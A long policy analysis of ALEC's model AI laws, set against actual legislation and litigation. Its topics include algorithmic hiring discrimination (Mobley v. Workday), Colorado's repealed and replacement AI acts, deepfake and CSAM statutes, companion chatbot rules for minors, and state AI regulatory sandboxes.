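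All three AI experiments tested general-purpose models that have since been replaced, using instructions written by researchers. They are evidence that such bias can occur, but weaker evidence about the products that employers and banks buy. Vendors hold the best data on those products and seldom have to release it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of existing law is a suit against Workday, which supplies recruiting software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that companies using Workday's AI tools had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

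Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so the suit depends on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue.

The stronger version of ALEC's safe harbor would probably have ended a similar claim under state law at that point, because without intent the applicants would have had to prove that Workday knowingly helped its customers discriminate. Federal claims would survive, since a state cannot narrow a federal statute. State claims still matter in this case, because Judge Lin let the applicants' claims under California law proceed in June 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the litigation.

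In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed and in July refused to allow an immediate appeal.

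An older applicant in California can therefore bring a federal claim that one in Illinois or Florida cannot. "Existing law" differs from state to state, and ALEC's act would preserve those differences.

The applicants' largest difficulty is now evidence. In September 2026 they asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It describes three separate features, built by two companies, that each customer turns on and configures.

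To belong to the age group, an applicant must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI. The company contends that there is no evidence this happened to the great majority of the 15,000. The applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. Law360 reports that in June the judge let Workday keep its own bias tests secret under attorney-client privilege.

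Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the AI made little difference, because most applications to any employer fail, and lists of rejections would look much the same whether or not a tool was biased. The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say employers using the software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every thirteen applications. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

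### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides of the policy debate can cite this case as support. In ALEC's favor, the applicants have gotten this far by relying on decades-old civil rights statutes, without any AI law. Software also leaves better records than a manager's intuition, and a tester can run thousands of identical resumes through it, which nobody can do with a human interviewer. A single judgment against Workday could change how thousands of employers screen applicants, and the threat of one gives every vendor a reason to fix its product now.

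But after almost four years, no court has decided whether any of the three features discriminates. The parties are still arguing over which applicants the AI scored, which a short notice at the time of application would have settled. Mobley is also unusual in having sued. An applicant who receives a form rejection cannot tell whether a person or a program made the choice, and ALEC's act would not change that.

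Government agencies could once make up for some of this, because they can investigate without waiting for an applicant to discover the tool. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order does not repeal the statutes, so private suits and state agencies can continue. But disparate impact enforcement now depends much more on individuals, who are the least likely to know that a tool rejected them.

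Existing law works better for loans than for hiring. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them, however it made the decision. No general rule like this covers hiring. A state could adopt one that applies whether a person or software rejects the applicant. Such a rule would be as neutral toward technology as ALEC's act and would do more for applicants, but employers would object to explaining every rejection.

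### Colorado's first law and its repeal

SB 24-205 was the country's first broad law on algorithmic discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems used in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. The companies that build these systems (developers) and the businesses that use them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's likely effects. They had to give people notice, reasons for an unfavorable decision, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal.

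Morabito objects that such a law puts a compliance burden on every company in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that uses it. The law exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties but had no similar exemption for small developers.

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law even when he signed it in May 2024. According to MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law*, he acknowledged that it would need changes before its February 2026 start date. Legislators failed to agree on any in the 2025 regular session and tried again in a special session that August.

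One bill in that session, SB25B-008, is a case study in Morabito's toolkit. State Senator Mark Baisley introduced the bill about a month after ALEC's members approved their model. *Concerning Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) has the same short title as ALEC's act and nearly the same main clause and safe harbor. It would also have repealed SB 24-205 entirely.

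According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025), Baisley began presenting the bill to a Senate committee at 3:29 p.m. on August 21, and by 3:40 the committee had voted it down three to two. Legislators could agree only on a delay. A Colorado General Assembly draft would have postponed the developers' duties until August 2027, but the law that passed moved the start date to June 30, 2026.

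Before that date, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the law, and the Justice Department entered the case against the state. President Trump had already singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 executive order, warning that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The warning has some basis, because a developer that fears a penalty may adjust an accurate tool until its results look equal. But SB 24-205 covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and disparate-impact law allows an employer to keep a tool that measures what the job requires. SB 24-205 would have led companies to adjust accurate tools mainly where they were unsure what it required.

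On April 27, 2026, the court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce it over the summer. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. xAI's challenge was still pending, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that the challenge could delay the new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

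### The replacement

The sponsors of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) include both Baisley and Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the 2024 law, and each got part of what he wanted. The new law drops the 2024 law's duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments. It also includes a version of ALEC's main clause, under which using an automated tool "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" liability for discrimination. But it keeps several duties to individuals that ALEC's act lacks, and its rule for developers is close to the reverse of ALEC's.

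| | ALEC's model act | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | No | Yes | No |
| Risk program and impact assessments | No | Yes, for deployers | No |
| Notice that a tool is in use | No | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Rights after an unfavorable decision | None beyond existing law | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
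| Developer's liability for a customer's discrimination | Only for intent or knowing help | Existing law, plus the duty of care | According to fault, if the customer used the tool as intended |
| Enforcement of the new duties | No new duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Under SB 26-189, a rejected job applicant would receive a plain description of the decision and of the tool's part in it. The applicant could then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant could have mistakes in the data corrected, such as a missing degree, but this right does not cover scores, predictions or opinions.

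The applicant could also ask a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it, must look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software. But employers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with 50,000 rejected applicants could probably refuse on that ground, although one with 50 could hardly do so, and large employers are the most likely to use software to screen applicants. The attorney general has to write rules on human review by January 2027.

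These rights would fill one of the gaps in Mobley's case, because applicants would know that a tool had influenced the decision and whose tool it was. But they would not reveal a disparate impact. In the example above, each of the 700 women the tool rejected would receive an accurate explanation of her own rejection, but none would learn that the men's pass rate was 20 points higher. An impact assessment under the old law might have revealed that difference, but SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

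The liability rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. A developer can share liability for discrimination under Colorado's existing civil rights laws if a customer used its tool as the developer intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. Courts will divide the fault, so if a jury awards $100,000 and finds the developer 70 percent responsible, the developer's share is $70,000.

A contract cannot shift that share to the customer, and Holland & Knight (2026) think companies should review their agreements with AI vendors immediately because of this change. The rule gives developers a financial reason to test their products, a reason ALEC's safe harbor would remove. But the law creates no new right to sue, so an applicant still needs a valid claim under the older statutes.

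Lawyers who advise businesses have mostly welcomed the change. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new law "narrower and more practical" than the old one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has long argued that companies should have to test automated systems for bias before using them and that people should be able to sue over violations. By that standard the new law is a retreat, because it requires no testing and only the attorney general can act if a company never sends the notices.

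Mandatory testing, however, also has a poor record. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the ratios between groups' selection rates. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the city lets employers judge whether the law covers them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

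Colorado may have similar trouble enforcing its notice requirements. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature provided $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

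## Deepfake crimes and the protection of children

ALEC accepts new prohibitions in one area, sexual deepfakes. Its *Stop Deepfake CSAM Act*, which covers images of children, became official policy on December 22, 2023, according to the page *Stop Deepfake CSAM Act* (2023) on ALEC Exposed, a site run by critics of ALEC. Members adopted the *Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act* the same month.

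Morabito defends the exception by arguing that the acts target "specific harmful conduct, not the underlying technology", that the harm is a "tangible, real-world problem", and that existing law may not cover it.

### What the two acts prohibit

The CSAM act makes it a state crime to knowingly possess or distribute material that shows a minor in sexual conduct, while knowing that the material is a deepfake depicting a minor. Sexual conduct includes simulated activity and whatever nudity the state already treats as unlawful. A second clause repeats the ban on distribution and adds advertising, exhibiting and selling, so a state could punish distributors more severely than people who only possess the material. ALEC leaves the criminal sentences blank for each state to fill in.

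Because the new offense requires knowledge that the images are deepfakes, it does not cover someone who collects them believing they are real photographs. A prosecutor might instead charge that person with attempting to possess real CSAM, since the act leaves other statutes in force. A sponsor could avoid this problem by requiring knowledge only that the material depicts a minor.

The intimate deepfake act amends the civil code and contains no fine or jail term, so the victim has to sue. This is less severe than its summary suggests. The summary describes an addition to the state's "revenge porn statute", which is usually a criminal law, and Morabito writes of holding criminals accountable. To win, the victim must show that the defendant intentionally or knowingly distributed a deepfake with the victim's face, did so to "coerce, harass, or intimidate", and knew or had reason to know that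 the victim had not agreed.

A successful plaintiff receives actual or statutory damages, whichever is greater, and ALEC suggests capping statutory damages at $10,000. A student who can prove only $500 in therapy bills could receive up to $10,000, while a teacher who lost $60,000 in salary could recover all of it. Juries may add punitive damages.

ALEC seems to have adapted the act from the Virginia law that Morabito uses as a case study. Both have a section headed "Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty" and list the same three kinds of intent. Virginia's law, however, creates a crime and covers nude images. ALEC's definition of sexual conduct lists only sexual acts, so its act does not cover a fake image that shows only nudity.

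Yet ALEC promoted the act by citing a case of fake nudes. ALEC's *Protecting Taylor Swift and All Americans from Illegal Deepfakes* (2024) described a New Jersey high school where students passed around AI-made nude photos of their classmates, including a 14-year-old. A state could prosecute over the 14-year-old's image under the CSAM act if its law treats that kind of nudity as unlawful, but an 18-year-old depicted in the same way would have no claim under the intimate deepfake act. Even if the images had shown sexual acts, the students who shared them could argue that they meant to amuse their friends, not to harass anyone.

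The act also exempts any deepfake with a disclosure clear enough for a reasonable person to understand that the event never happened. That makes sense for satire, but a caption reading "made with AI" does little to protect the person in a sexual deepfake, which is humiliating even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### The evidence of harm and of a gap in the law

There is good evidence that the harm is serious, but much less evidence of how common it is. The *Tracker*, a list of state bills from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes emotional trauma and damage to reputations and careers, and finds that most victims are women and children. Morabito cites a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by the nonprofit Thorn, in which 20 percent of teenagers reported experience with sextortion (threats to share someone's sexual images). That figure includes sextortion with real photographs,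 so it does not measure the problem the two acts address.

There was a gap in the law when ALEC acted. In early 2024, only ten states directly addressed AI-made content in their revenge pornography laws, according to a *USA Today* count that ALEC cited. States then closed the gap quickly, and in 2025 at least 46 had laws on deepfakes of one kind or the other, according to a Ballotpedia count that Morabito cites.

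The two counts measure different things. A state is among the 46 if it has a law on either CSAM or intimate deepfakes, so some of those states may still lack one of the two. Several also acted before ALEC did. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* dates Hawaii's law to June 2021, a Georgia law to May 2022 and Louisiana's to August 2023.

### Invented children and private possession

ALEC's CSAM act does not cover images of children who do not exist, however realistic, because it defines a minor as a natural person under 18. It defines a natural person as a human being "as distinguished from a person created by digital means".

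This limit follows constitutional law fairly closely. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban CSAM because producing it requires the abuse of a child. Congress later banned images that merely appeared to show minors, but the Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that such images encourage abusers and help them persuade children to take part, and that defendants could escape conviction by claiming that real photographs were computer-generated. The Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect, and held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

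The government can still punish people who make or distribute images of invented children if the images are obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A 2003 federal statute applies this test to sexual images of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

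The law treats possession differently. The Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material in their own homes, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it made an exception for CSAM that shows actual children. The Seventh Circuit case *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) concerns which of these rulings applies to AI images. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and of sending such material to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child.

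On August 25, 2026, the three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The charges for producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) stresses that the ruling covers only home possession of images that show no particular child. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) says Texas law may also face a constitutional test.

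The judges had "some concerns" about the old precedents but said they were not free to change them. One wrote separately that courts would benefit from more guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government had until November 23 to request Supreme Court review, unless it obtained an extension or first asked the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. No such request seems to have attracted notice.

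ALEC's act largely avoids the problem in *Anderegg* by requiring that the image depict a real child. Federal appeals courts have held, for example in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images made with a real child's face, because the images harm that child even if the body belongs to someone else. A state can therefore probably punish someone for possessing a deepfake of a recognizable classmate, even at home.

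But the requirement makes prosecution harder when nobody recognizes the face, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the image depicts an actual child. Image generators have made that much more difficult than it was in 2002. ALEC's model does not include a separate offense for producing or distributing obscene images of invented children, though a state could add one under current precedent.

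### Undressing apps and platforms

Neither act covers a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs, unless the company distributes the images itself. According to the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the Senate passed in 2026, hundreds of apps can quickly make sexual forgeries.

Morabito's distinction between conduct and technology works well for ordinary photo editors, which have many lawful uses, but poorly for apps designed to undress strangers in photos, because selling such an app is itself harmful conduct. Federal wiretap law bans the sale of devices that are primarily useful for secret eavesdropping while leaving ordinary recorders alone, and a state could write an equally narrow rule for undressing apps. Existing law also offers some recourse. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under California's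 unfair competition law.

ALEC's draft *Right of Publicity and Malicious Deepfake Act*, from June 2026, would go further than the 2023 acts. It would prohibit making a malicious deepfake for distribution, not just sharing one, and a disclaimer would not make a pornographic deepfake lawful. Like those acts, it would not cover the tools used to make deepfakes. The draft was not among the four policies that ALEC's technology task force adopted that summer.

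Both 2023 acts also exempt platforms that host images their users upload. A state would gain little by deleting the exemption, because Section 230 already overrides most state claims of this kind. But the exemption covers only information "provided by another information content provider", so it may not protect a platform whose own AI generator made the image at a user's request. In April 2026, NetChoice promoted bills with the same two names, which would place very little burden on the large technology companies it represents.

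For many victims, the platform matters more than the person who made the image. Blaze Media's *‘Take It Down Act’ targets deepfake perverts exploiting teens online* (2025) describes the case of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate turned her social media photo into a fake nude and circulated it on Snapchat. Authorities charged the student with a misdemeanor, but the images stayed online, and ALEC's acts would have left Berry in the same position.

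### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. According to Biometric Update, the act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid notice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that requirement. The act also makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent.

The table compares its rules for deepfakes of adults with ALEC's intimate deepfake act and the Virginia law behind it.

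| | ALEC's model act | Virginia's law | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers fake nudes without a sexual act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent or harm required | Intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | The same intent, plus malice | Intent to harm, or actual harm |
| Exempts labeled fakes | Yes | No express exemption | No express exemption |
| Who brings the case | The victim | State prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
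| Consequence | Damages | Up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine | Up to two years in prison |
| Removal by platforms | No | No | Within 48 hours of a valid notice |

The federal act would cover the New Jersey students much better than ALEC's would. Under the federal act, someone who shares a fake nude as a joke can be guilty if it causes psychological or reputational harm. For images of minors, the maximum sentence rises to three years.

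The criminal provisions applied immediately, but platforms had a year to build their removal systems. The FTC could not enforce the 48-hour rule until May 19, 2026, and half a year is too short to judge whether the rule works.

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the removal system threatens free expression, privacy and due process without doing much about the problem. The incentives support part of that objection, because the FTC can bring a case against a platform that ignores a valid notice, while the act protects one that removes a lawful image in good faith. The safe course for a platform is therefore to delete whatever someone complains about. But a slower process would leave victims exposed during the hours when an image spreads fastest.

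Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, introduced the Deepfake Liability Act in December 2025 to impose stronger duties on platforms. Deseret News (2025) reports that the bill would let platforms keep their legal protections only if they took reasonable care and had a reliable process for removing abusive images.

ALEC's two acts add much less now than they did in 2023. The CSAM act is still useful in a state whose law does not clearly cover possession of altered images of real children. The intimate deepfake act could give victims a right to sue in states that have only criminal penalties, and the DEFIANCE Act would create a similar right under federal law. A state could create this right without adopting ALEC's narrow definition of sexual conduct or its exemption for labeled fakes.

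### Companion chatbots

The toolkit has no model for companion chatbots, even though its timeline lists lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI over two teenagers' deaths. ALEC's *Communications and Technology / Model Policies* lists older models on teenagers and social media. The four policies the technology task force adopted in July 2026 include grants for police units that investigate online crimes against children, but none covers companion chatbots. The draft of ALEC's *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act* covers only chatbots their suppliers market as therapy.

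Many states have passed laws to protect children from AI chatbots without a model from ALEC. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists 11 laws that ten states had enacted in 2026 by June 23. The states include Idaho, Iowa and Tennessee as well as Colorado, New York and Washington.

Bills that address what Public Citizen calls "extreme harms" tend to pass, as one did in Nebraska. The legislature there enacted LB 1185, a bill of this kind, as part of LB 525. LB 939, which dealt with the manipulative features of chatbots, and LB 1083, which would have required companies to have a child safety plan, both failed.

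Public Citizen groups LB 525 with SB 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them.

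Seven of the 11 laws fall into this category. Washington's is the only one that Public Citizen credits without qualification with protecting minors from manipulative features. None of the 12 bills that would have let parents waive such protections became law. Public Citizen defined these categories and has its own, stricter model bill, but the results still show that legislators mostly passed rules about suicide, sexual content and disclosure, and were more reluctant to regulate how a chatbot builds a relationship.

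MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) finds that most of the bills require disclosure. Washington and New York require a reminder every three hours in long conversations. Some bills also forbid chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. The Trump administration, which opposes many state AI laws, has asked Congress to leave child safety laws alone.

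By ALEC's own standards, the case for a narrow chatbot law is nearly as good as the case for the deepfake acts. A rule about suicidal users targets a specific danger without restricting the technology in general. The evidence of harm is weaker, because lawsuits are only allegations and the cause of a suicide is hard to prove. ALEC could also reply that negligence and consumer protection law already apply, and Florida's suit against OpenAI is based on that premise. But a crisis procedure costs a company little and could help a child before a death, when a lawsuit would come too late.

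Conservatives are divided over the larger question of whether minors should use companion chatbots at all. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, has its own model bill, the SAFE CHAT Act, which would require companion chatbots, though not general-purpose ones, to verify that users are at least 18 (*The SAFE CHAT Act Summary*, 2025). EPPC's *Model Legislation* puts the burden of protecting children "squarely on the shoulders of the AI companies", which is hard to reconcile with ALEC's permissive default.

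Others on the right prefer liability. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the People-First Chatbot Bill in a press release from EPIC. The bill would treat chatbots as products and set liability standards for the harm they cause. It would leave more to companies' judgment than an age limit does, but expose them to larger and less predictable costs.

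Public Citizen's *Model State Law* would instead restrict features such as a chatbot's claims to have emotions, its portrayal of itself as a friend or romantic partner, and prompts to come back for emotional support. This would let a 15-year-old use a chatbot for homework, but the line between a friendly tutor and a simulated friend would be hard to draw.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes age checks for all users, time limits and a ban for minors. It recommends parental controls and a "child flag", which signals that a user is a minor. A flag would spare adults from proving their age, but it would protect only children whose parents or devices set it.

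Age limits also raise an unsettled constitutional question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, because states may keep such material from children. Most conversations with a companion chatbot are not pornographic, so a ban for minors looks more like California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which failed strict scrutiny. The comparison holds only if a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that it is, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death.

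The GUARD Act, a bill that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, would bar minors from AI companions nationwide. As introduced, it declares that protecting children from chatbots is "a compelling governmental interest". A court could agree and still strike down the ban if parental controls or a crisis procedure would protect children nearly as well.

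## AI offices and temporary exemptions from regulation

ALEC advises legislatures to rely on existing law, but they still have to find out which old rules block useful AI products and where the law has gaps. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would give this work to a small office under the state's attorney general. The office could also sign regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts in which a state eases specified rules or penalties for one company for a limited time. Utah has had such an office since May 2024.

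### The office and its inventories

The office would look for barriers to AI and gaps in the law, and propose ways to remove the barriers and fill the gaps. Any rule that hinders AI counts as a barrier under the act, but a gap counts only if existing law fails to prevent or remedy harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable".

Suppose the office learned that a licensing rule delays AI tutoring products by a month, and that chatbots may be making some teenagers lonelier. It could immediately recommend changing the licensing rule, but it would need proof of concrete harm before proposing anything about loneliness.

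The act provides for two inventories, one of the state's existing AI rules and one of the AI tools that state agencies use. The office reviews each rule and judges whether it achieves its purpose without impeding the technology. For each tool, an agency would report the vendor, the cost, the sources of data, whether an outsider has tested it, whether anyone has checked it for bias, and whether it makes decisions without a person.

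Legislators could use such a list to find out whether software is rejecting benefit claims. But under the act each agency "may" compile one, so an agency with an embarrassing tool could decline. A sponsor who wants a complete list could change "may" to "shall". Several states already had laws on such inventories by 2025, according to the American Medical Association (2025).

### How a company gets an exemption

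For example, a company might have an AI that reads hearing tests and recommends hearing aids, in a state that reserves this work for licensed specialists. The company would first apply to join the office's "learning laboratory", a research program on topics that the office chooses. The office may also invite companies to join. Either way, it considers how useful the product would be for studying those topics. The company then signs a participation agreement with the office and the agencies that regulate its field.

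To have a rule eased, the company has to apply again and show that:

- it has the expertise to develop and test the product responsibly
- it can meet its financial obligations during the test
- the product's potential benefits to consumers are substantial and "may outweigh" the identified risks
- it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks
- the size and length of the test suit the risks

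The benefit test is easy to pass, because a company only has to show that a net benefit is plausible. The agreement must then set limits on use, list safeguards and state what relief the company gets. The hearing company might receive permission to serve 500 adults in two counties while an audiologist checks every recommendation.

The act is less clear about how much the office could waive. Its definition of regulatory mitigation covers the timing of compensation to users, periods for fixing violations, reduced civil fines and "other terms" tailored to the technology. The first three soften the penalty for breaking a rule but do not make the conduct lawful. Another clause refers to requirements an agreement has "expressly waived", so ALEC evidently expected full waivers too. Utah used the same definition until 2026, when its legislature expressly authorized companies to use AI despite a rule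 that might impede it. A state that adopts ALEC's text would be wise to copy that change.

During the test, the company must keep records, make the reports its agreement requires and immediately disclose any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. An agreement lasts at most 12 months. The company can request one 12-month extension no later than 30 days before the agreement ends. The office may remove a company at any time for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again.

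The act expires after one year and can be renewed for one more. One year is too short for the agreements made under it. Utah's office signed its first agreement seven months after opening. If ALEC's office took as long, a 12-month agreement would outlast the office by seven months unless the legislature renewed the act, and the act makes no provision for tests still under way when it expires. Utah's 2024 law also had a one-year expiry, but legislators later moved it to July 2027, according to BABL AI's *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (2024, since updated).

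### Utah's law and the Texas sandbox

ALEC took most of its wording on the laboratory and the agreements from SB 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). ALEC moved the office from the Department of Commerce to the attorney general, added the inventories, and made open-source projects eligible.

ALEC also dropped the duties to the public that Utah's SB 149 imposes on companies, keeping only the relief it gives them. Under the Utah law, a business cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming generative AI. People in licensed occupations must prominently disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, and violations can cost up to $2,500 each.

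Utah changed its program in 2026 through HB 320, which passed both chambers without a dissenting vote, according to the Better Utah Institute. The office must now audit participants regularly, and it can grant two extensions instead of one. It can also sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how a rule applies to a product without waiving the rule. This makes sense for a company whose main problem is legal uncertainty.

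The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a broad AI law that the governor signed in June 2025, includes a sandbox. During a test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a participant for violating a rule that the state has waived. But the state cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions, such as those on AI intended to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. ALEC's act has no list of rules that cannot be waived, so an office could in principle ease almost any state requirement if the responsible agency agreed.

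| | ALEC's model act | Utah, 2024 | Utah, since May 2026 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Attorney general's office | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce | Department of Information Resources |
| Longest test | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years, or more for good cause |
| Regular reports | As the agreement requires | As the agreement requires | As the agreement requires | Every quarter |
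| Rules that an agreement cannot waive | None listed | None listed | None listed | TRAIGA's own prohibitions |

### Mental health chatbots

Utah's office chose mental health as its first topic in the summer of 2024. It consulted local health providers, national companies and start-ups, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. The legal difficulty was that only licensed people may provide therapy, but no sharp line separates therapy from a conversation about exam stress.

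In December 2024 the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, the developer of an app that schools could offer to teenagers (TechBuzz News (2024)). The company had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. If the app inadvertently provided therapy, the company had 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The concession was modest because it delayed a penalty but did not license the app to treat anyone.

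The office's recommendations led to HB 452, a 2025 Utah law that covers all suppliers of mental health chatbots. The law shows that an office whose job includes removing barriers can also recommend new consumer protections. Morabito presents it as proof that the laboratory works, but legislators took up the bill in the session that began a month after the ElizaChat agreement, too soon to have learned much from a 12-month test. HB 452 is therefore better evidence for consulting people before legislating than for granting exemptions.

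The table compares HB 452 with ALEC's model act on AI in mental health, using the draft that ALEC posted before the July 2026 vote.

| | Utah HB 452 | ALEC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks | At the first interaction |
| Selling users' health information | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
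| Advertising in conversations | Restricted | No rule |
| Policy a supplier must file to gain legal protection | Detailed, with a licensed therapist involved in development | States the chatbot's purposes and limits, the response to acute danger and how to report problems |
| What the protection covers | Liability under the law itself | Any claim about the chatbot's design or output, except for fraud, gross negligence or willful misconduct |
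| Maximum fine | $2,500 per violation | $2,000 per violation, only for knowingly and willfully failing to disclose |

The summary of HB 452's legal protection comes from Mondaq's *AI Use in Mental Health*, which adds that a supplier's procedures must put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

ALEC's legal protection, or safe harbor, is much broader. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to take an overdose, and the chatbot misses the warning because its developer carelessly failed to test it on slang. In most states the family could sue for negligence, a lack of reasonable care. If the supplier had registered under ALEC's draft and followed the policy it filed, the family would have to prove gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care.

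The supplier would have to describe how it responds to such emergencies, but the draft sets no minimum standard for the response and does not require the state to review it. An ordinary negligence claim against a supplier that doesn't register might still be possible, because the draft's general limit applies only to liability "under this section".

The safe harbor removes part of existing law, which departs from the toolkit's argument that existing law is the main safeguard. ALEC argues that therapists are scarce and that fear of lawsuits could keep chatbots from people who would otherwise get no care. That benefit could be large, but so could the harm. Shumate, a physician and lawyer who reviewed mental health AI bills in all 50 states, cites reports of self-harm and harmful clinical advice. A narrower safe harbor could protect only suppliers that meet a tested safety standard.

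The draft has two other weaknesses. It lets the state enforce only the disclosure rule, so the ban on selling health information has no stated penalty. It also presumes that a company in another state's sandbox meets the registration requirement if that sandbox requires a comparable policy. Utah's law states that an agreement is not a state endorsement, yet under ALEC's draft such an agreement could help a company qualify for a legal defense in another state.

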